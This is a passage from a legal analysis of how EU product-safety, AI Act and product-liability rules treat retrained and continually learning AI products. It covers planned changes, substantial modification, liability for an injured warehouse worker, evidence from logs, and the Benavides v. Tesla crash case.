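| AI Act duty | Closest rule in the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | What is missing until the delegated acts apply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk assessment, including the intended evolution of self-evolving behaviour | Little, as far as safety is concerned |
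| Data quality | Description of data and testing for some sensor-controlled machines | Quality criteria for the data |
| Logs | Record of safety decisions for self-evolving machines; record of software changes for all | On the narrow reading, a record of decisions by frozen models |
| Human oversight | Correction "at all times" for self-evolving machines; remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines | A general duty for other machines |
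| Accuracy and robustness | Reliable control systems; protection against corruption | Accuracy figures in the instructions |
| Quality management | Required only under full quality assurance (module H) | A duty for manufacturers that use other procedures |
| Monitoring and incident reports | General duties to act when a product turns out to be dangerous | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

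The gap therefore mostly concerns data, quality management and what happens after sale. It is wider for frozen models on the narrow reading, because that reading exempts them from the rules for self-evolving machines. After talking to manufacturers and others, the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, so the gap may affect few products.

Some machines will stay in the gap after August 2028. The forklift that Ståhl and Romani imagine could be one of them, because the Machinery Regulation's list has no entry for ordinary forklifts. If the forklift has a built-in frozen network and the narrow reading is correct, its AI is not high-risk, so the delegated acts need not cover it. The original AI Act would not have treated it as high-risk either. The new definition of "safety component" is less of an obstacle, because emergency braking is plainly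 a safety function under it, although Ståhl and Romani fear that a narrower definition could exclude systems like the forklift's emergency brake.

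## Updates and retraining after sale: when a changed product counts as new

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of lung disease in CT scans. The network doesn't change while hospitals use it, but the company wants to retrain it every quarter because hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes. Requiring a new conformity assessment for every retraining would mean four assessments a year, and the company would probably retrain less often than patients need. But if retraining never required a new assessment, the certificate would soon cover a version that hospitals no longer use.

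Full reassessment can be expensive even for a simple network. *Navigating the EU AI Act*, by Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), covers networks that inspect high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, in the factory. The paper assumes that each retraining requires comprehensive revalidation. A typical target is 95% confidence that the network detects at least 99% of defects. To meet it without any misses, the network must be tested on $\ln(1-0.95)/\ln(0.99)$ defective parts, which rounds up to 299. A manufacturer that retrained quarterly and used new parts each time would need about 1,200 defective parts a year.

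### Agreeing on changes before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies get approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the company should submit. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, names the plan's three parts, which for the lung software might contain the following:

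- a description of modifications: the company will retrain the same network on new scans, but will not add new diseases
- a modification protocol: how the company will choose and label scans, which patients it will keep out of training for the test, and what results a new version must achieve
- an impact assessment: the benefits and risks, such as better results on new scanners and worse ones on old scanners.

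The company can then make the described changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. If a version fails the acceptance criteria, the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the company record the failure and not release that version, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

One product with such a plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Its developers describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The first version used only the CT scan. The second adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those data are missing, the second version uses the original network.

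The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original, which were a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) above 30% and a specificity (the share of other patients whom it correctly clears) above 80%. Neither figure could be more than ten percentage points below the old version's. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version classified eight of them correctly and the old version the other two, so the update made the software worse for some patients even though it met the targets.

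If the company retrained quarterly and compared each version only with the previous one, a ten-point margin would be too generous, because sensitivity could fall by up to 40 points in a year. The fixed targets prevent this. Reusing the same 300 patients every quarter would also gradually weaken the test, as repeated use weakens a hidden test set.

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 had one, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in total by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so they may have become more common since.

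### Planned changes under EU law

Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, is similar. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after sale, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes any retraining foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so it hardly matters that "continues to learn" may not cover software whose maker retrains it every quarter and freezes each version.

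The AI Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what a plan must contain and does not prescribe acceptance criteria. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices such as the lung software until 2 August 2028.

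The EU's rule on continual learning comes from the AI Act, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) observes, and the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent. Under that regulation, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect safety or performance, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. The body then decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only an addendum to its certificate, which requires a review of just the change.

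Two EU advisory groups, one for medical devices and one for AI, have recommended that notified bodies disregard changes that count as planned under the AI Act. Their guidance is not binding, and Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will follow it, because a body that skips a review could face liability if the law turns out to have required one. The lung software's maker could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still have to notify its notified body four times a year.

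The Medical Device Regulation also requires software to give repeatable results, which makes quarterly retraining legally easier than continual learning. Each quarterly version of the lung software can meet this requirement while it is in use, but software that learns from every scan may give different results when a doctor submits the same scan twice.

### Three definitions of a substantial modification

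The European Union's Product Liability Directive mostly relies on the safety law for a product to define when a change makes it count as new. If that law sets no threshold, the Directive's own test applies.

| | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(16) | AI Act, Article 3(23) | Product Liability Directive, Article 4(18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that do not count | Those the manufacturer foresaw or planned | Those foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment | As in the relevant safety law; failing that, those foreseen in the initial risk assessment |
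| Effect the change must have | A new hazard or higher risk that requires certain added protective measures | Compliance with the high-risk requirements is affected, or the intended purpose changes | As in the relevant safety law; failing that, a change in performance, purpose or type that also changes the hazard, creates a new one or raises the risk |
| Result | New conformity assessment | New conformity assessment | New product for liability purposes |

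Medical device law has no general definition of a substantial modification, so a court would probably apply the Directive's test to the lung software until the AI Act's high-risk duties start in 2028. The article defining that test requires both a change in performance, purpose or type and an effect on the hazard or risk. Recital 39 describes the test more broadly, as if a change in risk alone were enough, but the article takes precedence.

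### Four changes and their consequences

The lung software is not machinery, so the Machinery Regulation column below applies the same changes to the camera that stops the palletising robot.

| Change | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining | Not substantial | Not substantial | Same product, same manufacturer |
| Unplanned retraining by the maker | New assessment only if it requires the listed protective measures | New assessment if it affects compliance or changes the purpose | New product if substantial; same manufacturer |
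| Drift through continual learning | Usually foreseen, so not substantial | New assessment if it goes beyond the documented changes and affects compliance | New product if substantial; same manufacturer |
| Customer's own fine-tuning | If substantial, a professional customer becomes the manufacturer and must have the result assessed | If substantial, the customer becomes the provider and must have the result assessed | If substantial and outside the maker's control, the customer becomes a manufacturer |

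A plan for retraining has to be fairly specific. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that two changes can use the same method and kind of data but have different benefits and risks. For example, the same method could be used to retrain the lung software to cope with a new scanner or to specialise it for a different diagnosis. A plan that promises only "improvements" would cover both changes, so an assessor should not accept it.

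For a camera with a type-examination certificate, a plan also saves less work than the table suggests, because for new units the maker must still go back to the notified body with any change that may affect conformity, even a planned one.

Unplanned retraining raises the question of what "affects compliance" means. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, by Ferrario (2026), gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients by priority. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but clinicians find that the explanations no longer help them.

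Stable accuracy is weak evidence that an update leaves compliance unaffected, because the AI Act's requirements also cover transparency and human oversight. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to either among those that can lead to a new assessment. Ferrario's own test is stricter than the Act's, since a system remains the same only if its function, its requirements for working properly and how well it meets them all stay the same. An unplanned retraining that raised accuracy might fail this test, and it is unclear whether an improvement "affects" compliance under the Act. The AI Office's guidelines should clarify this, because many retrainings are meant to improve the system.

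With continual learning, it may be impossible to say when the modification happened. If sensitivity falls by a tenth of a point each week, no single week's change is substantial, but after two years the software has lost about ten points. Under recital 40 of the European Union's Directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied when the modification "is actually made". This rule works for an update with a release date, but for gradual drift a court would have to choose a date. Dated copies of the parameters would help it choose.

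The Machinery Regulation fits drift even less well. It makes the person who "carries out" a substantial modification responsible for the result, but drift happens without anyone carrying it out. The manufacturer has also, by definition, foreseen most drift, because the risk assessment has to cover the machine's intended evolution.

A customer that fine-tunes a system can become responsible for it. Suppose a hospital trains the lung software further on its own scans. A deployer that modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes. If the change is substantial, the hospital needs a new assessment for its version, and the original company must cooperate with the hospital. The hospital avoids this if the company planned for local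 fine-tuning, within set limits, in the first assessment.

Under the Directive, a hospital that fine-tunes a company's software becomes a manufacturer only if the fine-tuning is a substantial modification made outside the company's control. The hospital does not have to resell the software, because under recital 40 the modified version counts as put into service when the hospital changes it. If the company authorised or consented to the fine-tuning, the change was within its control and it remains the liable manufacturer. Under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect another component is not consent, and a court might treat an open software interface the same way. A company that sells a tool for fine-tuning its software has probably consented.

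A hospital that becomes a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product its modification did not affect. This defence works for a replaced screen or a new user interface, but it is much harder to prove for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change any of the network's outputs. Proof is also difficult in Ferrario's example, where the hospital's engineers modify the triage software while the provider is retraining it, so it may be impossible to tell whose change caused an error.

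### What the machinery definition misses

The Machinery Regulation excludes any change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. Unlike the AI Act, it does not expressly require the original assessment to have included the plan. The camera's maker could write in its file that it will "retrain the network periodically" and later argue that it had planned every new version, including one that misses more people.

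Even an unforeseen increase in risk counts only if it requires either a guard or protective device whose addition makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or a measure to ensure stability or mechanical strength. These conditions suit physical changes, such as speeding up a press or lengthening a crane's arm, but they suit changes to a trained network badly. Suppose an unplanned retraining makes the camera miss twice as many crouching workers. The obvious remedy is to restore the old network, which involves neither kind of measure, so the retraining is arguably not substantial. If the factory instead adds a laser scanner and connects it to the safety controls, the same retraining looks like a substantial modification.

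A court could avoid this odd result by asking whether the retrained camera needs an additional protective device to be safe, whatever remedy the factory chooses. That reading would be sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid a new assessment would certainly contest it.

The gap is less serious when the camera's maker does the retraining, because the maker must correct, withdraw or recall the product if it has reason to believe that it does not comply with the European Union's Regulation. Importers and distributors also count as manufacturers as soon as they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, a much lower threshold than substantial modification. The gap is most serious when the factory, or an engineering firm working for it, retrains the camera, because they become manufacturers only if they make a substantial modification.

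The gap also affects liability, because for machines the Directive adopts the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification. If the engineering firm's retraining is not a substantial modification, the firm is not a manufacturer under the Directive. An injured worker would have to bring a fault claim against the firm under national law or sue the camera's maker, which could argue that the defect arose after sale and outside its control. According to Recital 40, continual learning can turn a product into a new one, but this will rarely happen with machines because the manufacturer has usually foreseen the learning.

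### How a substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit

The Directive requires an injured person to sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that can be held liable. This limit applies in addition to the ten-year expiry period (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear).

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for liability claims. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists software updates and continuous learning as possible causes of such a modification. If a hospital first receives the lung software in March 2027 and the company substantially modifies it in June 2033, claims over the modified version can arise until June 2043. If the hospital made the modification itself, the new period presumably applies to claims against the hospital. The Directive does not specify whether the new period also extends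 the original company's liability.

Updates that are not substantial modifications do not restart the period, and this includes planned retraining. By early 2037 the company will have released almost 40 versions under its plan, none of them a substantial modification. If the latest version misses a patient's lung disease that April, the patient has no claim under the Directive unless the 25-year limit applies, even though the faulty version is only a few weeks old. If the company had not planned the same change in advance, and the change had increased the risk, the patient could have claimed until 2047.

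A company that plans its changes therefore avoids both a new assessment and a longer period of liability. Skipping the assessment is reasonable, since an assessor has already examined the plan, but the shorter liability is harder to justify. According to the Directive's recitals, the ten-year limit exists because products age and safety standards rise, which is a poor reason to protect a company that recently replaced the network.

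### Software first sold before 9 December 2026

The Directive has no specific rule for software first sold before the Directive applied and updated later, so these cases depend on its general treatment of modifications.

Suppose a hospital installed the lung software on 1 December 2026. If the company retrains it in 2029 under its plan, the software probably remains under the 1985 directive, and claims expire in December 2036. If the company instead substantially modifies the software that year, it becomes a new product under the new Directive, and claims can arise until 2039.

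Which directive applies could decide a patient's case. Under the 1985 directive, it is uncertain whether software alone is a product, and a manufacturer can defend itself against a claim over a defect introduced by a later update by arguing that the defect arose after supply. The new Directive generally removes that defence for updates within the manufacturer's control.

An ordinary update supplied in 2029 is probably not a separate product when deciding which directive applies. Under the new Directive's recitals, such an update is part of the original product for the purposes of the ten-year limit, and it would be odd to treat it differently here. A patient harmed by the update could still argue that it is itself a product, first supplied in 2029. The wording gives this some support, because the Directive counts software as a product and refers to updates as components.

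A second hospital that first installs the same software on 10 December 2026 is probably covered by the new Directive. Two patients harmed by the same faulty update could then have different rights because their hospitals installed the software nine days apart.

The AI Act's transitional rule instead applies by model, and a model already on sale before August 2028 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The AI Omnibus does not specify whether retraining is such a change. The exemption for planned changes may not help either, because a model sold before that date has usually not had the AI Act assessment in which those changes could be planned. Depending on how authorities interpret "significant change", the lung software could lose its exemption with the first retraining after August 2028 or keep it for years.

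## A learning robot injures a worker: proving a claim under the Product Liability Directive

Suppose a company sells the learning warehouse robot in February 2027, when both the Machinery Regulation and the Product Liability Directive apply. At first the robot passes the end of one shelf row at 1 m/s. Its planner learns that the aisle beyond is nearly always empty, and by October the robot passes the same spot at 1.8 m/s. That month a packer steps out from behind the shelf, two metres in front of it. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 m/s², the robot could have stopped within 1 metre at its old speed, but now needs about 2.5 metres. It hits her at roughly 1 m/s and breaks her leg. The fixed speed limiter makes no difference, because its scanner detected a clear aisle until she appeared.

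The packer has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Damage is the easiest to prove, because hospital records show the broken leg. She can claim her medical costs, lost wages and, to the extent national law allows, compensation for pain and suffering. The defect and the causal link are harder to prove, because they depend on what the robot's trained planner did and why.

### Whom the packer can sue

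The robot is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), and so is the planner, since the definition includes software. According to the recitals, it makes no difference whether the software runs on the robot or in the cloud. Information is not a product, but a maker would probably fail if it argued that the parameters its robot learned on site are only information, because they are part of the software that drives the robot.

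Suppose the robot's maker is based outside the EU, bought the planner from a software company and sells through a European importer. Under Article 8, the packer can sue all three. The maker is liable for the whole robot, including the components it built in. The software company is liable if its planner was defective and made the robot defective. Because the maker is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, as is the maker's authorised representative if it has one. If there were no importer or authorised representative, she could sue a fulfilment service provider, such as a company that stores and ships the robots for the maker. If she cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month.

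Each liable company can be made to pay the full compensation, so the packer can collect it from whichever has the money and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. A small software company may have a contract in which the robot's maker promises not to recover any of the compensation from it, but that contract does not affect the packer's claim.

The software company has a defence that the others lack, because a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions it received. The company could argue that a planner is supposed to find fast routes, and that the robot's maker should have capped the speed at blind corners. The argument is fairly good here, but it would leave the maker and the importer liable. Developers who supply the planner as free open-source software outside any business are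 not liable, but a maker that builds it into a commercial robot is.

The packer's employer is not liable under the Directive unless it substantially modified the robot. National law on workplace accidents governs any claim against the employer. If an accident insurer has paid for her treatment and national law transfers her claim to the insurer, Article 5 lets it sue the maker.

### Whether the robot was defective

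The court has to ask what safety the public at large may expect, so how far this particular packer trusted the robot is irrelevant. Article 7 lists nine circumstances that the court must take into account. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes lapses of concentration. People in a warehouse will sometimes step into an aisle without looking, so the court should treat that as foreseeable. The maker could not rely on a warning sign on the shelf, because under the recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

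The court must also consider how the robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under Recital 32, people may legitimately expect a product's software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

The recital could be read broadly, as making the maker liable for any harm from unexpected learned behaviour, or narrowly, as only preventing the maker from defending itself by pointing out that nobody programmed the robot to speed up. The narrow reading is better because a recital cannot override the articles, which require a defect, and this one derives the maker's liability from what people may expect of the design. The two readings would lead to different results if the robot had learned to wait in an unusual but well-lit place and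 someone tripped over it. That behaviour is unexpected and causes harm, but the robot is arguably no more dangerous there than a parked trolley. In the packer's case both readings lead to the same result, because the design let the planner learn a speed at which the robot could not stop for someone stepping out from behind a shelf.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, discusses the "responsibility gap", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when a system behaves in ways its designers and operators could not fully anticipate. In response, it assigns each company in the supply chain its own engineering duties, but notes that these do not determine legal liability. The gap is much smaller in product liability than in a fault-based claim, because the packer does not have to show that anyone should have anticipated the new speed.

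Article 7 also determines the date by which the court judges the robot. This is normally the date of sale, but if the manufacturer retains control after that, it is the date on which the product left its control. A manufacturer that can still supply software updates has control, so if the robot's maker can send updates in October, the court applies the expectations of October. These differ little from the expectations at the sale eight months earlier, but after eight years the difference could be large. A better product or a later update does not by itself make the older version defective. If the maker releases a more cautious planner in November, the packer needs other evidence that the October planner was unsafe.

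Safety law is also relevant to the claim. If the maker never considered what the planner might learn to do at blind corners, it probably breached the Machinery Regulation's duty to assess the robot's intended evolution. The robot probably violates the Regulation's ban on hazardous changes during learning if its planner can raise the speed there to a dangerous level.

The whole purpose of the camera above the palletising cell is to prevent damage, and Article 7 requires the court to consider any failure of such a product to do so. If the camera fails to detect a worker, that is therefore evidence that it is defective, although a court need not treat a single failure as conclusive.

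### Defects that appear after sale

Under the 1985 directive, the maker could have argued that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the robot, because in February the robot passed the shelf at 1 m/s and could have stopped in time. The packer would have replied that the defect was the lack of a speed cap, which had existed from the first day. A court could reasonably have accepted either account.

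The new Directive keeps this exemption in Article 11(1)(c), but Article 11(2) removes it if the defect is due to one of the following and this is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as an online service that directs the robots' traffic
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates that are necessary to maintain safety
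- a substantial modification of the product.

The robot's learned speed counts as software. Recital 50 confirms that manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after sale through software within their control, including "machine-learning algorithms". The maker therefore loses the exemption whether it accepts the packer's account or insists on its own.

A maker probably could not avoid this by selling a robot that learns on site but cannot receive updates. It would give up one form of control, the power to update the robot, but under recital 50 software is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it. The maker supplied the original learning software, so it would probably still be liable for what that software learned. A maker that stops supporting old robots has a better chance of escaping liability for missing updates, because it can argue that it no longer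 controlled whether the robots received any.

Suppose that in July another customer reported a near miss at a shelf end and the maker did nothing. The Directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates, but a maker that could have supplied a necessary update cannot use the exemption for later defects. If the maker did supply a fix and the warehouse failed to install it, the maker is not responsible for the missing update. The packer could still argue that the original planner was defective. Under Article 13, the warehouse's failure would not reduce what the maker owes her, because she is not responsible for her employer's mistakes, though her own carelessness could reduce her compensation.

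The maker might also invoke the development-risk defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence would probably fail here, because the distance a robot needs to stop from a given speed can be calculated in advance.

### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, the packer can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. She must first present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. Her medical report, a photograph of the aisle and a colleague's statement that the robot had been getting faster should be enough.

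The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. For example, it can give her expert access to the planner's parameters but keep them out of the public file. It can also require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. A file of several million numbers would be useless to her. Under the recitals, the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. An order to run new experiments on the planner would go further, so her expert may have to do the testing.

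The recordings may be on the warehouse's server. If the packer sues only the maker and the importer, the warehouse is a third party, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Her access to the best evidence could then depend on the country where she works.

The Machinery Regulation requires makers of learning machines to keep some logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority. The better view is that this wording does not prevent an injured worker from obtaining and using the logs, though a maker might argue that it does, because it limits only the purpose for which the maker must keep them. Article 9 of the Directive makes no exception for records that a company keeps for an authority. Under recital 46, a court should also presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging equipment, which would make little sense if claimants could never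 use the logs.

A bigger problem is that the maker has to keep the record of safety-related decisions for only one year, while the packer has three years to sue. If she waits until 2029, the maker may have lawfully deleted the record of the accident and be unable to disclose it. She should ask the maker and the warehouse to preserve the data as soon as possible.

### What the robot's logs would show

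*Physical AI* recommends that a robot's event record link the identity of the system and its model to what the robot perceived, decided and did, its safety settings, any human interventions, and its update, maintenance and cybersecurity history. The Machinery Regulation does not clearly require all of this.

| Record | What it could prove | Whether the Machinery Regulation requires it |
|---|---|---|
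| Daily speed at the shelf end | The robot sped up from 1 to 1.8 m/s | Not expressly |
| Distance measured by the scanner and speed permitted by the limiter | The limiter treated the aisle as clear and allowed 1.8 m/s | Yes, as data on a safety-related decision, for one year |
| Moment at which braking began | Whether the robot reacted within half a second | Yes, if the safety software ordered the braking, for one year |
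| Versions of the safety software | Whether someone changed the limiter after sale | Yes, for five years after the upload |
| Dated copies of the planner's parameters | Whether the planner of February would have driven more slowly | Not expressly, though they are a simple way to show changes to the software |

The dated copies would be the most useful evidence of what learning contributed. An expert could run the February and October planners through the same recorded situation in a simulator. If the February planner approaches the shelf at 1 m/s and the October planner at 1.8 m/s, the learned change explains why the robot could not stop. Without the copies, the daily speeds would still show that the robot had sped up, but the maker could blame something else, such as a new map or a change in the floor.

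The logs could also help the maker. If they show that the robot was travelling at 1 m/s when the packer stepped out half a metre ahead of it, her case would be much weaker. Article 9 lets defendants request evidence too, so the maker can ask for any video she has.

### Recovered data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Evidence from a machine's computer was important in a recent American case. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

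As Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, immediately after the crash the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 they obtained the car's Autopilot computer from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

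The snapshot indicated that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Tesla argued from the same data that an attentive driver would have had time to react. This is plausible, since such a driver could have seen the end of the road before the system detected the vehicle.

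On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, and the company was told to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). Of that sum, $200 million was punitive (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving them. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant in its motion for a new trial.

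The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal.

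In a claim like this under the EU Directive, the court would presume a defect if Tesla had failed, intentionally or not, to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The driver's share of the blame would not reduce the compensation Tesla owed the victims, though Tesla might recover part of it from him under national law. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages, so most of the $243 million would have no equivalent.

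The presumption would not have solved the plaintiffs' main problem, which was showing that the data existed. A court can penalise a company for withholding data only if it has reason to believe the data exist, and in Florida a hacker had to find them first. The packer is better off to the extent that the law requires the robot to keep a record, because the maker cannot credibly claim that the record never existed.

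### The five presumptions

Article 10 lets the packer prove one fact and have the court presume another.

| What the packer shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The robot was defective |
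| The robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of the two is difficult to prove and likely |

Her best route is probably to show a breach of safety requirements, such as a risk assessment that ignored what the planner could learn, or a missing log. Once she establishes the defect, the causal link should follow, since a collision is the typical result of a robot driving too fast to stop.

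The rule on obvious malfunctions suits learned behaviour less well. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The worker could rely on this rule if the robot had suddenly driven into a wall, but a robot that delivers boxes quickly along a familiar route appears to be working properly.

The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most when no one can tell from the logs why the accident happened. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the technologies that can make proof too difficult. The packer must argue that proof is too difficult, but she need not prove it or explain how the AI system works. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker may rebut any of the five presumptions and may also dispute that proof was excessively difficult.

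### Evidence from other copies of the same product

A claimant may also be able to use evidence about other units. In *Boston Scientific*, German health insurers sought the cost of replacing two patients' pacemakers after the manufacturer issued a safety warning. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* explains that this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early, but nobody had established that either patient's device was faulty.

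In a case about pacemakers, the EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2015 that if devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the particular device is faulty. The Court also held the producer liable for the cost of surgery to replace the pacemakers. In a parallel case about implanted defibrillators, the manufacturer had recommended switching off one function instead of replacing the device, and the Court left it to the German courts to decide whether that was enough. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) reports that only four of 46,000 defibrillators had failed.

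The Court's reasoning about pacemakers fits identical copies of a frozen network even better. Most of the pacemakers might have worked for years, so the Court had to accept a defect that was only potential in each one. If tests prove that one camera's network misses crouching workers in dark jackets, every camera with the same parameters will miss them too. A worker injured in another factory would need to show that her camera ran the same version, and comparing the two files can establish this.

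The ruling is less useful to the packer, because after eight months her robot's parameters are unlike those of any other robot. A collision in another warehouse is weak evidence of what this planner had learned. But the robots share their learning method and fixed limits, so she should describe the defect as a design that allows the planner to learn unsafe speeds. Accidents in other warehouses would then be relevant.

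Courts may not extend the ruling this far. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, stresses that the ruling concerns products for which the public may expect a high standard of safety because of their nature, their users' vulnerability and their abnormal potential for damage. The camera is a good candidate because it may be the only thing that stops the arm, although factory workers are less vulnerable than patients with implants. Noerr thought the ruling might be limited to implants and was unsure whether one defect in a series would be enough. Recital 30 of the new Directive adopts the principle without limiting it to medical devices, but refers to a series in which one product is "already proven to be defective", a stricter condition than a potential defect.

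Sanchez Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, objected that the ruling would raise manufacturers' costs and that some patients might no longer be able to afford the devices. The objection is weaker for software, because a maker can usually correct thousands of copies with one update and without surgery.

### How close the presumptions come to reversing the burden of proof

Industry groups opposed the presumptions while lawmakers were negotiating the Directive. In a joint letter, EuroCommerce (2023) and other associations argued that broad exceptions with undefined terms would "de facto, lead to a reversal of the burden of proof" and encourage unjustified claims. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, cited a study in which 60–70% of cases were settled amicably and problems of evidence arose mainly with drugs and medical devices.

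Parliament and the Council explain in recitals 42 and 48 why injured people need help proving a claim. Manufacturers know much more than claimants about how their products work, and the usual standard of proof, often a high degree of probability, could make the right to compensation ineffective. Lawmakers still require claimants to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

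Lawmakers are right that the Directive's wording does not reverse the burden of proof. If it did, the packer would only have to show that the robot hit her, and the maker would have to prove that it was safe. The settlement figures are also weak evidence for industry's position, because what a company offers depends on what the claimant could prove in court, and the figures leave out people who never claimed because they had no evidence.

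The makers' objection is stronger when a court presumes both the defect and the causal link. The Directive does not define "likely". Suppose it means a probability above 50%. If a judge sees a 60% chance that a camera was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury, the claimant could win even though the chance that both are true is only 36%. If the judge required 90% for each, the combined chance would be at least 81%. Any system that examines the elements of a claim separately has this problem, but a lower standard of proof makes it worse.

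When behaviour is learned, the maker may be no better able than the claimant to explain what its network did. Its right to rebut the presumption is then of little use, and the result comes close to the reversal of the burden of proof that industry feared. But someone has to bear the loss when the cause is uncertain, and the maker chose to sell the product and could have built it to keep better records. A maker that saves copies of the planner's parameters has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption.

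Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has called on the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions.

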